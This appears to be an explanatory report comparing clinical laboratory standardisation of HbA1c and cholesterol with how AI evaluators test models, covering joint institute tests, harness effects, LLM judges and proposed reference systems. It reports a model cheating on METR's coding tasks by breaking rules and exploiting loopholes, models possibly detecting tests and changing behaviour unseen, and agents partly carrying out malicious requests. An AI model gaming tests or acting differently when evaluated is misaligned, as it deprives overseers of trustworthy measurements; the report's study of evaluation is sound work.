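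The case for separate targets is that the same average glucose may produce a different HbA1c in different groups, in which case a single target would lead to too much treatment in one group or too little in another. Specialists had not settled the matter by June 2025, when Elizabeth Selvin of Johns Hopkins University and David Nathan of Massachusetts General Hospital debated race-based targets at a meeting of NGSP's clinical advisers. For diagnosis, the commentary on Wheeler's study argues that doctors should already allow for African descent, because the G6PD variant is common and its effect is large.

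Ancestry is a poor guide to who carries the G6PD variant, however, since about 89% of African American men don't. A cutpoint of 5.7% for all of them would diagnose diabetes in many men whose HbA1c is only slightly raised, while a higher cutpoint, based on the group's higher average, would miss even more carriers. Other G6PD variants are common in regions with malaria, so the problem isn't limited to one group. Wheeler and colleagues suggest studying whether to test for the variant, or using glucose tests where G6PD deficiency is common. Either would address the cause and leave the cutpoint unchanged for people without the variant.

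### Tests that would expose these errors

NGSP's certificates don't cover variant samples, and CAP's supplier leaves them out of the blood it pools for surveys. Manufacturers also run their own devices for certification. In the IFCC's programme for manufacturers, all but two of 243 results in 2024 met the criteria, but 14 of the 19 point-of-care devices in the independent evaluation failed. The two figures cover different products, but they show how much a manufacturer's own results can differ from those of an independent test. Neither check can reveal a red-cell effect. If a patient's red cells are short-lived, the routine and reference methods give the same low number, so the routine method passes.

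Surveys could include samples with hemoglobin variants, and CAP has sent them out a few times, but it could not grade them because every laboratory whose method is prone to interference would have failed. Its supplier can find enough donors only for HbS trait, and because the law requires five graded samples, a variant sample would have to be a sixth, which would be expensive. Sacks thought CAP might send one to users of selected methods, which would be a sensible start because the risk differs so much between methods. For point-of-care devices, the nearest equivalent is to have an independent laboratory test several batches of reagent and publish the failures.

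Red-cell effects on HbA1c show up only when it is compared with glucose, as the African study did with glucose monitors. Fructosamine is a cheaper comparison, but it reflects only the past two to three weeks of glucose. It also rises in iron deficiency, so it can't reveal the error that iron deficiency causes in HbA1c.

Repeating an HbA1c test on the same analyser will usually reproduce any interference, so a laboratory that suspects a haemoglobin variant should use a different type of method. If the patient's red cells have an abnormal lifespan, every HbA1c method will be misleading. A man with the G6PD variant could have two HbA1c results of 5.9% and still have diabetes that a fasting glucose test would find.

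## How far do AI evaluators disagree about the same model?

AI evaluators have no equivalent of CAP's surveys. The closest they have are three joint tests by government AI institutes. The institutes belong to an international network founded in November 2024, whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

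Most of the tests use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. An evaluator runs the model on every task and reports, for example, the percentage it got right. The evaluator must also decide how to word the instructions (the prompt), how long an answer may be and how many attempts to allow. The institutes wanted to learn how much these choices affect the score.

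### The pilot of November 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested the same model, Llama-3.1 405B, on two benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes some questions that the text doesn't answer. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores, to which the last row adds the CV:

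| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after debugging | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7% |
| CV between institutes | 3.6% | 0.9% | 6.0% |

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams even used the same eight examples, yet their first results were 6.5 points apart. The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to the software that extracted the final answer from the model's text and to different limits on answer length. If a model is still reasoning when it reaches the limit, it never states its answer and the software marks it wrong. Singapore's error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than 60% of the errors it first counted came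 from the test rather than the model.

As with HbA1c, the CV depends on the scale. The first GSM8K results have a CV of 3.6% when calculated from right answers and 54% when calculated from wrong ones. Both figures are rough because they come from only three institutes.

The gap on SQuAD 2.0 was larger, and nobody had made a mistake. The score there is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

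Precision is the share of the model's answer that was right, and recall is the share of the right answer that the model gave. The American team asked the model to reason first and spent extra time improving the prompt. The British and Singaporean teams gave only basic instructions, though the Singaporean team added four examples. The American team's test was closer to measuring the best the model could do, while the other two were closer to measuring what a casual user would get.

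### The multilingual test of 2025

For the next exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts to test whether two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, refused harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. The test covered ten languages and five kinds of harm, including privacy violations and violent crime. Singapore ran the whole test, and Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin parts on their own systems with nearly the same settings. This came close to a laboratory survey, but the network's summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), does not give the size of the difference between the runs.

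The exercise did measure how often an automated judge, a separate AI model that decides whether each answer is acceptable, disagreed with human graders. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), Vij, Chua and colleagues report that the judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The rate was above 5% in six of the ten languages. In the most common type of disagreement, the model gave a warning followed by harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

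The Japanese team's detailed results show that such errors can be systematic, not just random. Of 400 answers from one model, the human graders rejected 81 and the judge rejected 41, all of them among those 81. The two agreed on 90% of the answers, but an evaluator relying on the judge would have reported a failure rate of 10% instead of 20%. For the other model, the judge rejected 11 of the 30 answers that the human graders rejected.

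High agreement is also easier to reach when most answers are acceptable. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two graders who rejected 20% and 10% of the answers at random would still agree about 74% of the time. The kappa for the Japanese results is therefore only about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of automated judges, includes a study in which kappa averaged 0.49 when judges and people compared two answers and 0.31 when they graded answers one at a time. Agreement was especially low in Bengali.

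The human graders are not a reference method either. In the Japanese part, they could see which model had written an answer and what the judge had decided, which may have made the grades more similar. Graders in different places also applied different standards. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt was not a valid test there.

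The British institute also ran Mistral Large on two cybersecurity benchmarks, with more than 130,000 attempts in total. The members had already agreed on the prompts and software, which saved time later. But only one institute ran these tests, so they can't show whether agreeing on the set-up would have produced matching scores.

### The agent test of July 2025

The largest exercise tested AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser or command line to carry out tasks in several steps. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe its two parts in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*.

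In the first part of the exercise, Singapore tested two models in nine languages on tasks involving fraud and leaks of private information, with two other models as judges. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the judges disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average. These rates were generally higher than in the earlier multilingual test, though the models and tasks had also changed. An agent leaves a long record of actions, so there is more to interpret. Some agents began carrying out a malicious request, then stopped to ask a question. People counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some judges passed it because the harm never happened.

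The second part used two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench with 40 tasks and Intercode with 79. Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office ran them on two models. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Each institute then changed different settings:

- **Attempts.** One model solved 57% of the Intercode tasks on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did so on 49%. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.
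- **Token limit.** On Cybench, one model reached the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts. Doubling the limit still produced almost no extra successes, so the model was using up its tokens without getting closer to a solution.
- **Temperature.** This setting controls how random a model's output is. Raising it lowered the success rate of one model and hardly affected the other.
- **Prompts and tools.** Changing the prompt or removing one tool made no significant difference.

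The models also ran into faults in the test environment, such as missing files, on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Some of those failures may be due more to the environment than to the model.

Seah and colleagues pooled the runs in a statistical model with terms for the benchmark, the AI model and the settings, but none for the institute that ran the test. The statistical model can therefore estimate how a change in temperature affects a score, but not how far apart two institutes' scores would be if each tested the same AI model in its usual way.

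### One model on two harnesses

Bigger gaps have since appeared within the results of single organisations. ARC Prize, a non-profit, runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that a model has to work out by playing. In September 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software, prompts, tools and limits within which an evaluator tests a model.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The Provider Adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard run. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with reasoning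 turned off, 34 points more than on the Standard harness with reasoning at the maximum.

An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown the same sensitivity. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its ARC-AGI-3 scores tripled when it enabled retained reasoning and condensed conversations (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*).

Readers can easily compare scores from different harnesses by mistake. TNW, a technology news site, reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and that its own launch coverage did the same. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra was still far ahead on that harness, but by about 55 points rather than 92.

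### One set of runs, three answers

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ran into a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). It normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. METR (2026) found more of this cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

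Suppose a model tries ten tasks of the same length. It solves three properly, completes four by cheating and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If METR discards the four cheating attempts, the rate is 50%, but is based on only six tasks.

The choice of how to count cheating changed Sol's result more than twentyfold. According to the trade magazine R&D World, its time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours. The confidence interval for that figure ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because discarding the attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The lowest figure put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, both from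 Anthropic, so Sol's rank among its competitors also depended on how cheating was counted.

### Faults of procedure and differences in what is measured

The joint tests and the two OpenAI cases suggest seven main causes of disagreement:

| Cause | Measured example | Effect | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task version | Malay translation of a prompt | the model refused a harmless task | procedure |
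| Prompt | Llama-3.1 on SQuAD 2.0 | 73.3% to 82.7% | what is measured |
| Harness | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% or 99.9% | mostly what is measured |
| Number of attempts | two models on Intercode | mixed results on 49% and 57% of tasks | either |
| Grading | judge and people on 400 Japanese answers | 10% or 20% unacceptable | either |
| Spending limit | Llama-3.1 on GSM8K | part of a 6.5-point gap | usually procedure |
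| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | what is measured |

In the Malay example, Vij and colleagues describe a prompt that asked the model to translate the English word "Hello" into Spanish. The Malay translation of the prompt changed the word to "Helo", and the model refused because "Helo" is not an English word. The evaluator can correct this kind of error, as the Singaporean institute corrected its GSM8K score, and everyone will accept the new result.

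Evaluators can't settle a disagreement about what to measure by comparing code. Laboratories had the same problem when one reported HbA1 and another reported HbA1c for the same patient, since both numbers could be right. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the network's members accept both best-case tests and tests of expected use, depending on the purpose. Two evaluators could therefore follow the network's advice and still get scores as far apart as those on SQuAD 2.0.

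The number of attempts can be a matter of procedure or of definition. Too few attempts leave random scatter in the score, which more attempts would reduce. But evaluators may also count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, then

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a task 20% of the time scores 20% on it under the usual average, but 89% if it gets ten attempts and needs only one success. The 89% is closer to what an attacker who can keep trying would see, while the 20% is closer to what a customer who needs the work done in one attempt would see.

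Harnesses are the hardest to classify. A standard harness treats every model alike, which helps in comparing models, but it may leave out features that customers have. A harness with the developer's own features may be closer to real use, but the score then reflects both the model and the software. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that each step from testing a model to testing a whole system, and then several agents, adds sources of variance.

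### No regular survey

No organisation regularly has many evaluators test an identical model and publishes how much their results differ. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) counted only three published joint exercises in November 2026. They found that the institutes leading each exercise ran the models, while others mostly translated, graded or wrote tasks. Kenya's institute, for example, had no documented model runs. Of the three exercises, only the pilot has side-by-side scores from separate institutes. It has three scores on each of two benchmarks, far fewer than even CAP's first national survey collected.

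Newer projects do not fill the gap. In July 2026 the network finished its first guidance on good practice, which includes advice on making settings and scoring comparable. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) mentions no new joint test. The same month, NIST started a programme that tests many models on data their developers can't see. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, NIST does all the testing, so the programme can rank models but can't show how evaluators differ.

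The ARC-AGI-3 and METR results each came from one organisation that published its alternatives side by side. They show how far apart two evaluators could be if they made different choices, but not how often evaluators do so. Without a survey, nobody can yet say whether the typical gap between two evaluators is one point or ten.

Evaluators may also need the developers' consent to publish such gaps. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol because METR had received sensitive information. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asking AI companies to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from company staff's.

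## Could a similar reference system bring AI evaluators' scores into agreement?

AI evaluators are roughly where clinical laboratories were before the first surveys. In 2025 and 2026, measurement institutes and researchers proposed several parts of a reference system for AI, but no published proposal appears to combine all the parts that worked for cholesterol and HbA1c.

### Who has proposed what

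*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) calls AI evaluation "a sort of wild-west of largely incommensurable practices and incomparable results". Perrier wants researchers to borrow from metrology, the science of measurement, and from psychometrics, which infers abilities from test answers. They would define each attribute they want to measure, then work out what kind of scale suits it. The proposal is an outline and doesn't include a procedure for comparing evaluators.

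National measurement institutes have offered more practical help. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) maintains the UK's standards for physical units. Its *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* argues that such institutes could supply standard datasets, uncertainty estimates and traceable test methods, and that they are independent of AI companies. NPL admits that the institutes' thoroughness makes them slow and that they have far less money and staff than large technology companies. It would leave routine certification of AI systems to others.

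The British government has funded some of this work. Its contract notice service, Find a Tender, lists £10.5 million before tax for NPL to run a Centre for AI Measurement from April 2026 to March 2030. That is about £2.6 million a year for all kinds of AI testing, while CDC's cholesterol programmes cost about $1.7 million a year. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* lists more "repeatable and comparable" testing as an aim and gives a launch date of 10 November 2026. The plans on that page don't include reference models or surveys of evaluators.

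The association of European measurement institutes, EURAMET (2025), invited research proposals on the traceable measurement of AI outputs. At NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) proposed statistical models that split the variation in benchmark scores into its sources. A survey organiser would also need to separate these sources.

Critics have mostly written about standardized AI testing in general, not about reference models. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that evaluators can't judge an agent by comparing its final output with a reference answer, because how consistent the agent is and how it fails also matter. This is a good reason to measure more than one thing, but evaluators can still measure consistency, for example by running each task ten times, and compare their results.

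*Reality Check* (2025) accepts that metrology provides methods for estimating uncertainty, but objects that current testing leaves out the people and organisations that use AI. This objection is harder to answer, because evaluators could agree perfectly on a benchmark score and still know little about what a model does in a hospital or a bank.

### What would play each clinical part

The comparison below is an inference from the clinical record, because none of the proposals goes through the parts one by one.

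| Clinical part | Nearest AI counterpart | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Defined quantity | Written protocol for tasks, harness, attempts and grading | Agreement on one protocol for each purpose |
| Reference method | Slow run with many attempts and human grading | An agreed procedure |
| Stable reference material | Frozen model | Agreed scores |
| Reference laboratories | Government AI institutes and measurement institutes | Regular comparisons with one another |
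| Certified analysers | Shared test software | Certification |
| Regular surveys | Three joint tests | A schedule and many participants |
| Enforcement | Voluntary guidance | A duty to take part |

**Defined quantity.** Mathematical ability can't be weighed out, so the test procedure has to define the score, as the DCCT's column defined its HbA1c scale. Even a simple measure can have several definitions. Researchers found perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, calculated per token, per word and per byte, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, which describes a shared format for reporting results.

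*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the July guidance from the government institutes' network now called NAAIMES, tells evaluators to grade every model's answers by the same criteria. It allows them to vary prompts and settings when they want to find the best a model can do. A reference system would therefore need at least two defined scores for each benchmark, one under fixed conditions and one after a stated amount of effort to improve the result. Evaluators would have to report them under different names, as laboratories eventually did with HbA1 and HbA1c.

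A reference method for AI could be slow and expensive, like the Abell-Kendall method. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) advises evaluators who want to measure the model itself to test it with several harnesses and report how much their conclusions change. If a customer will use the model with one particular harness, the evaluator measures the model and harness together.

People would have to do some of the grading. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents free software that corrects an AI judge's results by comparing them with human grades on a random sample of answers. Suppose a judge rejects 12% of 5,000 answers. If people grade 400 of them and their rejection rate is 10 percentage points higher than the judge's on the same 400, the corrected rejection rate is about 22%.

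Uncertainty in the human scale limits this correction. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) shows mathematically that adding more AI judgments can't remove that uncertainty. Similarly, a laboratory can't make up for an uncertain calibrator by measuring the patient's sample again.

**Stable reference material.** A frozen model is one whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) no longer change. Unlike serum, it doesn't spoil and can be copied exactly for every evaluator. However, NAAIMES warns that companies hosting the same model may run it at different numerical precision or with different limits on text length. Results can also vary even when the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, is set to zero. The reference material would therefore have to include the weights, the software that runs them and the settings.

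The nearest existing example comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. *AILuminate* (2025) grades how often a system gives unsafe answers relative to a reference system. The reference combines the two best-scoring systems among those with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, using the worse of their two scores.

Dividing a new system's rate of unsafe answers by the reference's rate cancels some of the automated grader's errors. If the reference gives unsafe answers 2% of the time and the new system does so 4% of the time, the ratio is 2. A grader that counts 50% too many unsafe answers reports 3% and 6%, and the ratio is still 2. But a grader that adds one percentage point to every system's rate reports 3% and 5%, which gives a ratio of about 1.7.

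MLCommons expects its reference to improve as better small systems appear, so the standard will become stricter over time. That may suit a safety grade, but it makes scores from different years hard to compare. CDC and NGSP, by contrast, worked hard to keep their scales from changing.

**Choosing the frozen models.** *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) tested 22 models as fixed opponents for ranking other models, using more than 850,000 comparisons. The strongest and weakest models made the worst opponents. One strong model, o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 test items, so those items gave no information about how the others differed. Frozen models that score close to 0% or 100% would have a similar weakness.

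Plenty of models have been tested on older benchmarks. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) used about 3,500 to 4,700 models at a time to put sets of test questions on a common difficulty scale. This works because every model answered every question. But few models have been run on the newest and most expensive agent tests.

**Reference laboratories and software.** NIST (2026) launched a testing programme in July that uses common metrics and scoring for every model, which could make it a reference laboratory. But a single laboratory can't show by itself whether its results are right, which is why CDC compared its method with NIST's and NGSP has laboratories on three continents.

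The software packages Inspect and Moonshot already handle much of the work of running a test. NAAIMES recommends such packages because evaluators who write their own code make more mistakes. Nobody appears to certify these packages the way CDC certifies cholesterol analysers. NIST lists measurement tools for AI but states that a listing is not an endorsement or validation.

ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, requires them to take part in proficiency testing or other comparisons between laboratories, according to Eurachem's *Interlaboratory comparisons other than proficiency testing* (2024). An AI evaluator that wanted to meet this standard would need such a comparison to join.

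*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI agents, calls for a similar check on the auditors' tools. It cites one company that tested its own checking tool on 60 cases, with 2,940 evaluations. The tool raised no false alarms on 60 cases without faults, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%. The study covered only one tool and did not include the agent failures that the proposal is about.

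For enforcement, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes independent auditors, a standard process and contract terms that stop companies from choosing a lenient auditor. It would let auditors choose their own methods, which protects their independence, but their scores would not be comparable unless they also ran some of the same tests.

### A worked recalibration

Suppose three frozen models have agreed reference scores of 30, 50 and 70 on a benchmark. Evaluator B tests them and gets 24, 42 and 60. The three points lie on a straight line:

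B's score = 0.9 × reference score − 3

B can turn the line around to correct later results:

corrected score = (B's score + 3) ÷ 0.9

When evaluator B tests a new model and gets 51, the corrected score is (51 + 3) ÷ 0.9, or 60. If the reference evaluator also gets 60 for this model, the correction has removed a nine-point error.

If each of B's four scores has a standard error of 2 points from one run to the next, and the reference scores are exact, the corrected score of 60 has a standard error of about 2.7 points and a 95% range of roughly 55 to 65. Using nine frozen models instead of three would reduce the standard error only to about 2.4, because most of the uncertainty comes from the single test of the new model.

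The line is also reliable only between 30 and 70. It predicts an impossible −3 at a reference score of 0, and a new model's score of 90 would be far above any score B used to fit the line.

Now suppose the new model relies on a tool that B's harness lacks, such as a web browser. The frozen models are older and never used that tool, so B's results for them don't change. B gives the new model 38 and corrects that score to about 46, but the reference score is still 60. In clinical terms, the frozen models were not commutable with the new one.

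The correction reduced B's error from 22 points to 14. But the result now appears to trace back to agreed reference scores, and nothing in B's records would show the remaining error. A correction can also make a result worse. If B's harness happened to suit the new model and gave 62, the corrected score would be about 72, and the error would grow from 2 points to 12.

Clinical chemists would check for this by measuring the same fresh patient samples with both methods. The equivalent for AI would be for B and a reference evaluator to test the same current models. CDC asks manufacturers for at least 40 samples. Finding 40 current models that differ enough from one another would be difficult, especially for the most advanced systems, and two full sets of agent tests would be expensive.

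### Do harnesses affect all models equally?

Recalibration works if a harness raises or lowers every model's score in a predictable way. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of AI agents on medical tasks, separates the relevant effects:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run variation

The harness effect is like a method's calibration bias, and an evaluator can estimate it with frozen models. The interaction is the extra gain or loss when a particular model runs in a particular harness. It corresponds to a matrix effect, and an evaluator can't estimate it for a new model from frozen models.

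The evidence on the size of the interaction between model and harness is mixed. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on five harnesses for compliance with banking rules, with 156 cases for each pairing. Averaged over the models, compliance ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1% across harnesses. But one model, qwen3.8-flash-next, was the most compliant of the four on a harness with a reviewer (93.6%) and the least compliant when it had to search for the policy (82.1%). Another model's results hardly changed across harnesses. The test for interaction gave a p-value of 0.07, so chance could explain the pattern.

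*When Agents Fail* (2026) also found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* found that harnesses can affect which tasks an agent solves without changing its overall score. Two evaluators using different harnesses might therefore report the same total for a model that solved quite different tasks for each of them, and a survey that compared only totals would miss the difference.

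*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) looks more favourable to recalibration. Across many benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses (0.451 against 0.087, on the raw scale of the scores). However, its statistical model has no term for interaction between harness and model, so it assumes that each harness affects every model equally. The study shows that harnesses matter less than models on average, but not whether a correction based on old models would hold for a new one.

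### The case for a reference system

Many differences between evaluators come from faults that a comparison would expose. In the institutes' pilot, most of the gap on GSM8K disappeared after the teams compared code. IBM Research reports that when its team reran tasks from HELM, a public leaderboard, the results mostly matched the official ones, and the team could investigate the exceptions.

Faults in how a harness is connected to a benchmark can change scores much more than the real differences between harnesses do. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. In the paper's own tests, eight of the twelve differences between two harnesses on the same model were within 5 points, on a pool of tasks large enough for a firm estimate. If most properly connected harnesses are that close,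 finding the badly connected ones would remove much of the disagreement.

A few software packages could also serve many evaluators. Fixing a fault in Inspect or Moonshot would fix it for everyone who uses the package, just as CDC reached laboratories through the makers of their analysers.

The survey would also cost little to start, because the organiser would not need donors or have to post vials. It could publish one frozen model, one set of tasks and one protocol, and ask each evaluator to return its score with full records. Evaluators would have to use the same tasks. NAAIMES suggests using 70% to 80% of a benchmark to adjust prompts and keeping the rest for the final score. If two evaluators each held back their own random 100 tasks from a benchmark of 400, their scores would typically differ by several points because of the choice of tasks alone.

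Frozen models are therefore probably more useful for finding faults through surveys than for recalibrating scores. A limit on answer length, for example, lowers the scores of models that reason at length and has little effect on the others. No single recalibration line would correct that error for every model, but a survey could reveal it, and the evaluator could then raise the limit.

### The case against

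Unlike cholesterol, AI models change within months. Perrier lists this among the main obstacles, along with poorly defined attributes and results that depend heavily on context. A set of frozen models would start to become outdated as soon as developers released models that used new tools or reasoned in new ways. The organiser would have to replace the set often and measure the old and new sets side by side each time, as the TSH committee plans to do with its serum panels. Every replacement would add uncertainty to the scale.

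Test tasks also leak into training data. A frozen model can't learn a task that evaluators publish later, but a newer model may have trained on it. Both evaluators would then score the frozen models correctly and agree on a score for the new model that partly reflects memorisation. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes that organisers write tests before a model's release and keep them secret until the test, like school exams. NIST's hidden test data serve the same purpose. However, secrecy makes a survey harder to run, because sending tasks to 50 evaluators creates 50 more places from which they could leak.

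Scores also depend on how hard the evaluator tries to draw out a model's ability. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, its developer's own harness. The paper asks evaluators to disclose the harness they use. Disclosure would explain the gap but not close it, because the developer's harness may be a fair test of what customers will get.

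A more unusual difficulty is that models may behave differently during a test. NAAIMES warns that cues in the input can change a model's behaviour, and that a model may detect a test without showing this in its written reasoning. Laboratory staff could give a survey sample special care, but the serum did not change. Disguising the test might help, but nobody can be sure the disguise has worked.

Finally, no study links AI test scores to real harm, as the DCCT linked HbA1c to diabetic complications. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from NIST's AI centre, Keller, Steed and Bergman list as an open question how well tests before release predict a model's effects afterwards. Without an answer, evaluators could agree on a scale but would have no evidence that scores on it predict harm.

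This last objection doesn't rule out a survey. CDC's work with cholesterol laboratories in the 1960s helped researchers run the studies that later linked cholesterol to heart disease. Researchers who want to compare test scores with real incidents across many models will also need scores that mean the same thing from one evaluator to the next.

### Which disagreements would shrink

The joint tests and the cases from ARC Prize and METR pointed to seven causes of disagreement. The table gives the likely effect of shared protocols, frozen models and regular surveys on each. These effects are inferences, since nobody has tried such a system.

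| Cause | Would shrink | Would remain | Agreement could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task version | Mistranslations, outdated copies | Differences in local law | A faulty task that everyone uses |
| Prompt | Accidental differences in wording | Basic or carefully tuned instructions | A shared prompt that suits some models badly |
| Harness | Faulty connections to the benchmark | Interactions with particular models | A tool missing from the standard harness |
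| Number of attempts | Scatter from too few runs | Average success or at least one success | Little |
| Grading | Unclear rules, unchecked AI judges | Honest differences between people | A lenient judge that everyone uses |
| Spending limit | Answers cut short by accident | Different budgets for different uses | A limit that is too low for newer models |
| Treatment of cheating | Unstated counting rules | Which rule is right | Cheating that no evaluator detects |

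The second column contains mostly mistakes, which surveys are good at finding. Most entries in the third column are choices about what to measure, so evaluators would have to report separate scores or agree on a convention.

The last column describes errors that all evaluators share, which don't show up when their scores are compared. Greater agreement could make these errors harder to notice. If all evaluators adopt one AI judge, their scores will move closer together whether or not the judge is right. UK AISI reports that the judges in the institutes' agent test were more lenient than people in most languages. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), which compared 42 AI judges with about 88,000 human labels, argues that agreement among AI judges is not the same as agreement with people.

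Checking against published scores carries a similar risk. NAAIMES advises evaluators to confirm that their early results are broadly consistent with the developer's, and to investigate large gaps. This is a sensible way to catch a badly hosted model, but an evaluator who looks for faults only when the scores differ will tend to end up with the developer's score, including any error in it. Evaluators could guard against this by submitting their survey results before they see anyone else's, as CDC required of laboratories seeking a certificate.

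### What this means for safety thresholds

Some safety rules require extra precautions when a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities passes a cutpoint. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) argues that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins around such cutpoints.

In the worked example, suppose extra precautions apply at a reference score of 60 or above. Without recalibration, evaluator B would give a model exactly at that threshold a 51, and the developer would release it without the precautions. With recalibration, B would give it a 60. Because the standard error is 2.7 points, a regulator who wanted to catch 95% of models at the threshold would have to require precautions at corrected scores of about 55.6 and above.

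Harnesses would also affect some models more than others, which would add to that margin. If this effect typically shifted a new model's score by 5 points in either direction, the combined standard error would be about 5.7, and the regulator would have to act on scores of about 51 or higher. Testing each new model on several harnesses would narrow this margin more than better agreement on the frozen models, which would have almost no effect. Even with the wider margin, the regulator would have missed the model that needed a missing tool, because B corrected its score to 46.

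When evaluators disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold for a dangerous ability, the highest score that other evaluators can reproduce is a better guide than the average, provided it doesn't come from leaked tasks or cheating. If the pilot's three reading-comprehension scores (73.3%, 77.5% and 82.7%) had measured a dangerous ability with a threshold of 80%, their average of 77.8% would have put the model below the threshold, even though one team had shown that the model could exceed it.

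The threshold would still lack evidence like the link to eye damage that supported the HbA1c cutpoint. Doctors relied on glucose tests until that cutpoint was ready. Regulators who can't wait for an outcome study could likewise base decisions on several kinds of evidence. A single benchmark score near a cutpoint would then lead to further tests before anyone relied on it.
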